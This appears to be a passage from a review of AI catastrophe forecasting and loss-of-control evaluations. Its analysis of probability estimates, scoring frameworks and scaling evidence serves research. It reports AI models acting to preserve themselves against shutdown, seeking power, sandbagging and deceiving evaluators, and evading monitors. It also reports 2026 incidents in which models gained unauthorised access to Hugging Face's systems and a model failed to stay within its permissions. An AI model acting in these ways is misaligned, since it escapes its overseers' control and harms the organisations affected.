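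The researchers wrote 75 precise questions from these interviews, and eight superforecasters rated them. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. These are the top five from each source, with the average share of the oracle's value:

| Question | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
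| AI systems deprive many people in a country of assets, votes, movement or services | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep-learning revenue | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Success in aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
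| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Parity between human and machine intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
| Compute restrictions | Platforms | 0.13% |

Compute appears on this list in the question about restrictions, but the leading question scored almost 50 times higher. The restrictions question is about policy, not whether a model trained with more compute is more dangerous. The superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about advanced capabilities and whether anyone had aligned an AI. The researchers call the evidence for this difference weak. There were eight raters, some of whom gave snap judgements, so one person's strong view could change an average a lot.

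In both studies, forecasters put the risk higher if there is an early accident. In the first, the median concerned participant put catastrophe at 32% after a warning shot and 22% without one. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the second, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot. An accident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten leaders into acting, and he did not find it obvious which effect would be larger. Forecasters need to decide this before they can tell whether an incident should raise or lower their total estimate.

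### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. In his review of the book, the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog split the risk into a chain of the usual form, giving a probability that things go well at each of five stages.

| Way to avoid disaster | Chance it works, if the earlier ones fail | Remaining risk |
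|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see near-misses and shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, asked the blogger what the stages meant. The first covers all time until the very distant future and includes the possibility of a worldwide ban, so the blogger's doubt that superintelligence is feasible must be less than 10%. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for Carlsmith and the superforecasters, the first stage accounts for about 3% of the reduction from certainty to 2.6%. The two alignment stages account for 66%, the shutdown stage for 25% and the last stage for 6%. Nearly all of his optimism therefore comes from his expectations about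 how AI systems will behave and how people will respond.

Harms objects that this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, and replied that he assumes at each stage that the earlier ones have failed and that people can also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. But he had also defended some of his numbers by taking "the outside view on each step", judging each step by how uncertain such things usually are. Harms shows how this can mislead with an example in which multiplying raises the risk instead of lowering it. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year seems reasonable, the chance of catastrophe comes out at 63%, mostly because there are so many steps.

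The two 70% figures look to me like the weakest point. If ordinary training failed to align a superintelligence, that would be some evidence that alignment is hard, so the next method should look less promising. Bentham's Bulldog may have allowed for this. If he didn't, and the second 70% should be 50%, the total would be 4.3%.

They also disagree about the evidence for the first 70%. Bentham's Bulldog points out that today's models are friendly after training on human feedback, in which developers reward the answers people prefer. Harms thinks models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm when they misbehave. He adds that a model rewarded for pleasing people learns to tell them what they want to hear, and cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became sycophantic after training on users' approval. More capable models could help settle this dispute, but only if somebody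 observes how they behave with real power.

The 2.6% excludes catastrophe through human misuse of AI, and Bentham's Bulldog puts that risk separately at 8%. Harms would also include the risks of a single hostile system among many friendly ones and of a gradual loss of human control through competition.

### An eleven-claim estimate and its discounts

Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, argues that anyone who rejects AI doom must accept at least one of eleven claims. Three are about capability: that artificial general intelligence is not coming soon, that AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence, and that it will not be a physical threat. Four are about what AI would do: that intelligence brings moral goodness, that AI will not try to conquer the universe, that aligning a superintelligence is tractable, and that an unaligned one would spare us. Two are about control: that the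 development process is safe and that capabilities will rise at a manageable pace. The last two are that solving alignment would bring peace and that worrying about doom is bad reasoning.

One writer who debated Shapira in 2025 gave each claim a probability and arrived at a 37.5% chance of doom. This seemed far too high to the writer, who reduced it to 3.38% because past predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, superforecasters give much lower numbers, and the company insiders and officials with the best information did not seem alarmed.

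A year later, the same calculation gave 42.2% and the final figure was 17.42%. The writer had always found two of the capability claims implausible, and now thought that general intelligence would most likely exist by 2040. Reports of AI systems doing things they acknowledged to be wrong made the writer less confident that intelligence brings goodness. Public reaction to a series of AI incidents made the writer more hopeful that people would identify a misaligned system and stop it in time, but the writer's confidence in this was still only 30%. Aldred thought the experts might have overlooked this galvanising effect.

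These changes explain little of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42%. Reducing 42.2% by the same proportion as the year before would have given about 3.8%. The rest of the rise came from dropping two of the discounts and weakening the third. The writer now reasons that earlier doomsayers were mostly not experts in the technology they feared, and that nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction. Several AI companies have also begun to warn of existential danger.

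Only the superforecasters kept their influence, with a weight of 60%. In a 2026 survey their median for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, so the final figure is

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

An average of this kind cannot fall below 0.4 × 42.22%, or 16.9%, however unlikely the superforecasters think catastrophe is. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives about 4.9%. The writer calls the 60% weight arbitrary and mentions that a logarithmic adjustment was possible. But the choice between the two averages changes the result by a factor of more than three, far more than a year of new evidence about the eleven claims did.

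There is some reason to trust superforecasters less on AI. In the 2022 tournament they expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But this was an error about capability, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100. Their risk estimates were low because of what they expected such AI to do and how they expected people to respond, and the Olympiad result is little evidence about either.

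### Undivided estimates

Most surveys ask for one number. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median equals Carlsmith's original figure, but the question has no end date and includes misuse by people, so the match does not confirm Carlsmith's premises.

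Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds little evidence. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

A single number has no stages, so it avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but it doesn't show the reasons behind the estimate. A researcher who answered 5% in 2023 may have doubted that very capable AI was possible, or may have expected it and trusted people to control it. Progress since then should have raised the estimate substantially in the first case and hardly at all in the second, but the survey doesn't show which case applies.

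## Scoring loss-of-control conditions in present-day models

The probabilities in the previous sections are judgements, mostly about systems that did not yet exist. Some researchers now test existing models for the conditions that a takeover would require. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three such conditions in 13 large language models and multiplied the results to give each model a single score.

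### Three factors and 29 tasks

The framework borrows from criminological theories that explain harmful conduct by motivation, ability and weak supervision occurring together. Huang and colleagues divide their three factors into 13 aspects and measure these with 29 tasks. Each task gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias in favour of AI, sycophancy | 10 |
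| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy, cyber capability, capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, sandbagging, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

Situational awareness here means that a model recognises its own circumstances, including whether anyone is monitoring it. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by deliberately performing badly.

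To test self-preservation, the researchers choose dilemmas that a model always answers the same way. They then add a threat to the model's survival if it repeats that answer, and count how often it switches. To test power-seeking, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about power without giving it a task. They also ask it to plan a task under increasing pressure, and check whether its plans include gathering resources for itself.

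The autonomy tasks cover software engineering and the individual steps a model would need to copy itself to another machine. To test for sandbagging, the researchers ask the model the same questions twice, telling it once that it is being evaluated before release and once that it is in unmonitored use. They count lower accuracy when the model is told it is being evaluated as concealment.

Evaluators testing a capability help the model do as well as it can, but when they test a propensity, or disposition, they have to leave the choice to the model, because a model that misbehaves on instruction has shown only that it is able to. Good behaviour in a propensity test is hard to interpret, since the model may have recognised the test or the evaluators may not have found the situation that would make it misbehave. The worst behaviour they find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst it might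 do.

The motive tasks mostly measure propensity and the capability tasks measure capability, but the evasion tasks mix the two. Spotting a monitoring program among other files is a skill. The persuasion tasks also test skill, because the researchers tell the model to persuade another AI to accept a false belief or agree to a harmful request. A high evasion score therefore does not show that a model tends to evade monitoring without being told to.

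Some of the motive tasks are also questionable. One of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues count this towards misaligned motive, but a careful assistant would also ask often.

### How the scores combine

The score for an aspect is the average of its tasks, and the score for a factor is the average of its aspects. The loss-of-control score, LoC, is the product of the three factors:

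LoC = M × C × E

Huang and colleagues multiply a model's scores for misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). For example, a model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.096. A score near zero on any factor brings the total close to zero. They justify this by arguing that people can still control a capable model with bad motives if it cannot evade their monitoring.

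Averaging within each factor can hide an extreme result. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on power-seeking and 0.1 on each of the other four motive aspects, while another scores 0.26 on all five. Both get 0.26 for motive, though the first seems much more worrying.

The 13 models' totals ran from 0.06 to 0.17. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and several openly available models, five of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Sycophancy and bias in favour of AI were the most pronounced motives, and many models scored about 0.5 or higher on them. Curiosity was generally lower, while self-preservation and power-seeking fell in between and varied widely between models. Three of the Qwen models have an optional "thinking" mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Turning it on raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%.

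The models differed little on the CBRN tasks, where scores ran from 0.58 to 0.74, more on autonomy and cyber capability, and most on evasion. Within evasion, the average score was 0.71 for situational awareness but only 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotage. Most models could tell they were being monitored, but far fewer acted on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored high on awareness and took little action against monitoring, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was much more inclined to act. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often in the simulations the researchers used to check their score.

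### Checking the score against simulated failures

Nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios in isolated computer environments. Each scenario combines one aspect from each factor. In one, an agent has to process a large file on a shared computer that is running out of memory. The researchers watch whether it shuts down another program to free up memory and then describes this to the monitor as routine housekeeping. They wrote 20 versions of each scenario, for a total of 400 cases. A case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out the dangerous behaviour and the monitor, an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, misses it.

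The correlation between each model's overall LoC score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.57 when every combination of model and scenario counted separately, with scores based only on the aspects relevant to that scenario. Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation in failure rates between models and about a third of the variation between combinations.

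Some of this gap is expected, because a failure rate based on 20 cases is noisy and averaging over 400 removes much of the noise. The higher figure, 0.84, is also uncertain. With 13 models, its usual 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the five Qwen models are probably too alike to count as independent data points.

A bigger difficulty is that the scenarios push the agents towards misbehaviour. In one published example, the instructions tell the agent to hide a copy of a malicious program before deleting the original. An agent that complies may be following orders or playing a part, so its failure is weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. The score can still help predict which models will behave badly under this kind of pressure. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept.

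They also tried to reduce the risk in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which failed in 32% of cases. They trained it further on examples of good behaviour for the three motive aspects where it scored above 0.3, and its failure rate fell to 25%. Its average on five tests of general ability fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion this model was best at reduced the failure rate again, to 22%. The experiment is good evidence that changes to motive and monitoring can reduce failures with little loss of ability, though it tested only one model in the same simulations.

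### Why the score is not a probability of takeover

A multiplied score resembles Carlsmith's product, but its factors mean different things. His 40% for premise 3 is a conditional probability, whereas a motive score of 0.4 is an average of results such as the share of questions on which a model chose the power-seeking answer. Doubling the number of easy questions would change the motive score even if the model stayed the same.

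The three factors are also not conditional on one another. The chain rule would need the chance that a model evades monitoring in situations where it has a bad motive and the ability to act on it, but Huang and colleagues measure evasion separately, on different tasks. They acknowledge that their formula does not specify how the factors interact.

In the paper's simulations, Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases, yet no model's overall score was above 0.17. Even there, the score did not equal the probability of failure. A score can correlate with failure and rank models by risk without equaling that probability.

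The researchers describe scores of 0.06 to 0.17 as below the level that might enable loss of control. The scores are low partly because they are products of several factors. A score of 0.17 corresponds to a geometric mean of about 0.55 per factor, which sounds much less reassuring. It is safer to use the scores to compare models with one another than to compare any model with a danger threshold.

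The score also leaves out most of what happens after a model misbehaves. It doesn't include a date, the number of copies running or the access people give them. It roughly covers the capability and disposition parts of Carlsmith's argument, but not whether misbehaviour would spread, whether people would correct it or whether humanity would permanently lose power.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) take a safety engineering approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They treat control as something maintained by a whole system of people, software and sensors, and point out that it can fail even when every component works as intended. For example, an operator might receive an accurate warning too late to act on it, which a test of the model alone would miss.

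### Rating the tests themselves

A score's usefulness also depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Uuk and colleagues rated the studies they reviewed on three kinds of validity.

Needham and colleagues tested whether language models know when someone is evaluating them. A model may have seen public test questions during training, so it could recognise them from memory without understanding its own situation. The reviewers rated the study's construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) as insufficient.

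A test has content validity if it covers the whole of the property it is meant to measure. To replicate on its own, a model would have to obtain computing resources, copy itself, avoid detection and keep running. Black and colleagues tested many of the component tasks, but a model that can do each step separately may not be able to do them all in sequence. The autonomy score in Huang and colleagues' framework has the same limitation.

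Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in fictional crises where the models faced shutdown, and some acted harmfully to prevent it. The scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to protect its goal. Models rarely face such a stark choice in real deployments, so the results may not hold outside the experiment.

Three reviewers independently rated each study "reasonable," "proceed with caution," or "insufficient" on each kind of validity. A study that covered several properties received separate ratings for each, for a total of 25 assessments. None received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. The reviewers then judged the evidence for eight properties, using these ratings and whether each result supported or contradicted the property.

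| Judgement | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from a sound measure), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure), self-preservation, strategic deception |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |

The last row seems to contradict the results of Huang and colleagues, in which situational awareness was the models' highest score in the evasion group. Part of the reason may be that the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, while several of the 13 models are newer. The tests also differ. The reviewers were looking for evidence that a model understands what it is and how it came about, which is a broader achievement than finding a monitoring program in a folder.

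The judgements depend a good deal on how strict the reviewers are. All three reviewers agreed on 60% of the individual ratings, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. Stricter standards would make six of the eight properties speculative. More generous standards would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible and reverse the verdict on situational awareness. Strategic deception is the most robust finding, because it remains at least weakly plausible under every standard tested.

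Uuk and colleagues warn that weak evidence does not mean low risk. The ratings are low mainly because the tests are artificial, and only rarely because a good test found nothing. Realistic tests of the most dangerous properties might be irresponsible, since researchers should not check whether a model can escape by giving it a real opportunity. Models also improve while reviewers are still assessing the previous generation. However, the choice of studies biases the review towards overstating the evidence, because it favours influential papers, which tend to report striking results. Even these papers did not support a stronger verdict.

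The reviewers refused to combine the eight judgements into an estimate for loss of control, on the grounds that no validated model shows how the properties combine. Huang and colleagues propose a model but test it only against simulations they designed. Their model is best treated as a hypothesis that has some early support.

### The incidents of 2026

Two events in 2026 provide evidence from outside planned experiments. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000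 recorded events from the attack, which took place over a weekend.

During cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune reported that the models were looking for answers to the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and concluded in August that the models seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

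Neither explanation involves hostility, and the behaviour resembles that of Carlsmith's imagined grid manager when it breaks into other computers. The incident therefore supports the claim that an ordinary objective can lead a model to seek unauthorised access, which matters for premise 3. It is weaker evidence for the premise as a whole, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and the breach does not show that a well-behaved version would have been much harder to make.

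For premise 1, the incident shows that agents can carry out a long series of actions against a real company. Their successful break-in does not establish that they outperform the best human hackers, which Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability would require.

The breach caused far less than the $1 trillion in damage that premise 4 requires. If its total damage were $100 million, an illustrative figure, it would take 10,000 such incidents to reach $1 trillion. The model mainly responsible was an internal one being tested, so the case is closer to the laboratory escapes that Carlsmith left out of his premises than to a failure after deployment.

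The response to the Hugging Face breach gives mixed evidence about whether people would correct such failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. This supports Carlsmith's worry that people will respond inadequately to warning shots. However, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before it knew who was behind it. This is weak evidence against premise 5, since stopping one intrusion is much easier than regaining control after a trillion dollars of damage.

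The other event is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The tests give some support to premise 3, because they suggest that OpenAI had built a useful model before it could make the model dependable. The decision counts against premise 4, which requires people to deploy such systems, but one company's decision does not show that its competitors would do the same.

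To illustrate how such evidence could affect Carlsmith's estimate, suppose these events are twice as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. The odds on premise 3 then double, and its probability rises from 40% to 57%, which raises his product from 5.1% to 7.3%. Suppose also that Hugging Face's success in containing the attack is 1.5 times as likely if premise 5 is false as if it is true. Premise 5 then falls from 40% to 31%, and the product falls to 5.6%. A forecaster could learn a lot from the year's incidents about how models behave and how people respond, and still end up with almost the same total.

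## What training compute says about each factor

A regulator who applies a compute trigger may know little about a model except roughly how many operations went into training it. That number is more useful for some of Carlsmith's premises than for others. The link between compute and a premise is strong if more compute reliably goes with a higher or lower probability and researchers know roughly how large the effect is. It is partial if the relationship holds on average but fails in important cases, and weak if compute bears on the premise only indirectly. It is unknown if studies disagree even about the direction of the effect.

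### Capability

The fullest argument from compute to capability is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the forecast Carlsmith used for premise 1. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, sets out the main assumption, which is that compute is a key bottleneck. If it is, a forecaster can use compute, which is measurable, as a proxy for progress.

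Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so she used reference points from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which gave a median requirement of about 10^28 FLOP. Another was the computation it took for human brains to evolve, which gave a median of about 10^41 FLOP. She gave 90% of the weight to these and several other reference points, and 10% to the possibility that they were all much too low.

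She then estimated when somebody could afford a training run of the required size, using forecasts of hardware prices, willingness to spend and progress in algorithms. Suppose that TAI would take 10^30 FLOP with today's methods and that better algorithms cut this tenfold every ten years. Suppose also that the largest affordable run is 10^26 FLOP and grows tenfold every three years. The gap is four powers of ten and shrinks by 0.1 + 0.33 = 0.43 powers of ten a year, so it closes after about nine years. If the requirement is really 10^34 FLOP, the gap closes after about eighteen and a half years. An error of ten thousand times in the requirement therefore moves the date by only about nine years, so even a very uncertain estimate can produce a usable forecast. The date is also sensitive to spending. If the largest run grows tenfold only every six years, the original nine years become fifteen.

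Repeating this for every possible requirement and weighting each by its probability gives the chance that the compute is affordable by a given year. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's best guess was about 46% by 2050. Her median date for TAI itself was also 2050, and in August 2022 she changed it to 2040.

Her forecast concerns the whole world, but regulators using a trigger have to sort individual models, so they need to know how closely a model's abilities follow its compute. Over wide ranges, the relationship is close. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a language model's prediction errors fall along smooth curves as researchers increase its size, data and compute, and that some of these curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models from five families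 and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between training compute and factual accuracy, where 1 would mean that the models came in exactly the same order on both.

GPT-5 fits this pattern poorly. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new whole-numbered GPT. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Following the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP before any fine-tuning, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

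Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text, and in post-training developers adjust its behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive by teaching models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training spends $20 million and $2 million instead, which cuts the cost of the final run to about a ninth. OpenAI probably lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

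Epoch AI expected this dip to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon rival pre-training compute. It thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. But other models besides GPT-5 also broke the pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, a rate that compounds to about 56-fold over that period. Most of the best-performing models in that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much and did not clearly beat its rivals.

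A model's abilities can also grow after training. *Beyond Training* describes how developers can have a model reason for longer or try many answers, and can give it tools and a lasting memory, all without changing its training compute. Many recent forecasts therefore start from the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This trend includes gains from every source, but a forecaster can add a model to it only once the model exists.

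A thousandfold difference in training compute between two models is strong evidence about their relative capability, but a threefold difference is only partial evidence. Regulators most need to tell rival frontier models apart, and their training compute often differs by only a small factor.

### Incentives

A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to earn the money back, and agents that can do whole jobs may be the most lucrative thing to sell. High training compute therefore seems to be a sign of strong incentives to build APS systems. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million. Few firms can spend that much, which seems to limit how many have this incentive.

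The effect of training cost on what developers build depends on how much each system would earn. Suppose a chatbot would bring in $600 million over its lifetime and a planning agent $900 million, and both cost the same to train. If training costs $500 million, both make a profit. At $700 million only the agent does, and at $1 billion neither does. So a rising cost first pushes developers towards the agent and then gives them a reason to build neither.

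Carlsmith's premise 2 assumes that premise 1 is true, and therefore that APS systems are already affordable. The $1 billion case counts against premise 1, so using it to lower the probability of premise 2 as well would count the same doubt twice. Excluding that case, higher costs either raise the probability of premise 2 or leave it unchanged.

The premise could hold even with few firms, because one rich developer with a strong incentive could be enough to satisfy it. The few firms at the frontier also face competition from open models that run on a personal computer and trail theirs by less than a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that a company with such a short lead would struggle to hold its market if its models stopped improving, so it has to keep improving them or find another advantage.

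This pressure does not always produce larger training runs. Epoch AI thinks competition was one reason OpenAI chose to train GPT-5 with less compute, because a larger run would have taken too long. If so, a regulator who inferred weaker incentives from the smaller total would have been wrong. The final run is also a poor measure of what a company has invested. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and most of its 2024 compute went to experiments.

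Training compute is therefore weak evidence for premise 2. Carlsmith already gives the premise 80%, so even raising it to 100% would increase his product only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

### Alignment difficulty

Scale could plausibly help alignment, hurt it, or do neither. A larger model may understand better what people want and learn more from safety training. It may also be better at finding loopholes in a badly chosen reward and at noticing when someone is testing it. Alternatively, its disposition may depend mostly on what developers reward in post-training, which until recently took a small share of the compute.

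Early evidence suggested that scale worsens misalignment. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models were more sycophantic, a result Hadshar cited. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) contrasts this with another 2022 result, that larger models were harder to provoke into harmful answers after safety training.

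Few researchers have compared behaviour with training compute itself, but Ren and colleagues did so for 27 models. Each of their test cases pressures the model to make a false claim, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They also ask the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If its neutral answers are consistent and it contradicts them under pressure, they count a lie. Models trained with more compute tended to lie more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between compute and honesty. Ren and colleagues conclude that good honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning.

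Part of this correlation could come from the scoring, which doesn't count a model as lying if it evades the question or has no consistent belief about the answer. A weak model that doesn't know the US poverty rate, for example, can't lie about it. Larger models knew more facts, so they had more opportunities to contradict their own beliefs.

*DeepSight* (2026) later found the opposite on the same benchmark. Open models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged 0.47 and smaller ones averaged 0.40, where higher scores mean more honest behaviour. The larger models also scored higher on two other honesty tests, 0.80 to 0.67 and 0.66 to 0.56. The two groups may differ in many ways besides size, so this comparison is no better than Ren and colleagues' result as evidence of what size causes. But it makes it hard to claim that the negative correlation holds generally.

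Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can lead it to express harmful attitudes about unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure code and on insecure code, and compared the two versions of each model. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.9 for 13 models. Only two open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed the effect in both repetitions of the experiment. An earlier study of models with up to 32 billion parameters had found a negative correlation that was not statistically significant.

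This looks like evidence that larger models are harder to align, but premise 3 depends on how much harder it is to build the safe version than an attractive unsafe one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned the coding task before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven cases where broad misalignment appeared, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Even for the largest models, the safe version lost little skill. Early stopping works only if developers can see the misalignment, and Carlsmith worries about systems that hide it.

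Eshuijs and colleagues give the clearest reason to doubt that model size has a single effect. They trained the same 11 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated settings. In each setting, half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers that pleased them, such as encouragement to take up smoking. They then measured how far each model learned to exploit those users.

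Larger models exploited users less when they played a life coach and their instructions described the user's character (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). They exploited users more when they were a general assistant giving similar advice (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72). Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the setting, including the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt marked the vulnerable users. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the result is better evidence that the correlation can change sign than of what happens at larger scales.

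Stated preferences about power are just as mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred how strongly they favoured each one. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam were more opposed to future changes in their own values, which is worrying, but they were also less drawn to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Their liking for non-coercive power showed no trend with exam score. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, and the paper says its results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

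If larger models are better at recognising tests, evaluators will miss more of their flaws. Researchers have looked for signs of this using a simple classifier that tries to separate test prompts from ordinary ones based on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this awareness increases predictably with model size, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The analysis excluded the Qwen family because its results were anomalous.

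*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports a less consistent pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's best result for Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 for the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models grew. Whether test recognition rises with size seems to depend on which model families researchers study.

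*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was neutral, and the other added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. In tasks that used tools, models with higher scores on capability benchmarks generally deceived less under these inducements, while in coding they tended weakly to deceive more. In long tasks, many models had deception rates close to 100%, which left little room for capability to make a difference.

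In the same study, two models of similar ability deceived at very different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored similarly on the benchmark for long tasks. Under inducement, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 48% of long tasks and GLM 5.3-Flash in 94%. Circumstances mattered at least as much as the model. Grok 4.5 deceived in only 3% of neutral long tasks and in more than 99% of induced ones.

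*SysAdmin* (2026) tested power-seeking itself by having frontier models run a simulated computer system, and estimated that each model sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases. The method detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly told to seek power, so the low rates probably don't come from a faulty detector. But a trend across model sizes would be hard to find when every model scores so close to zero.

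Scale may also change the kind of mistakes models make. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into two parts. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has a bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has variance. The total error is

error = bias² + variance

and they call the share that comes from variance "incoherence". In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions they became less so, although that trend was noisy.

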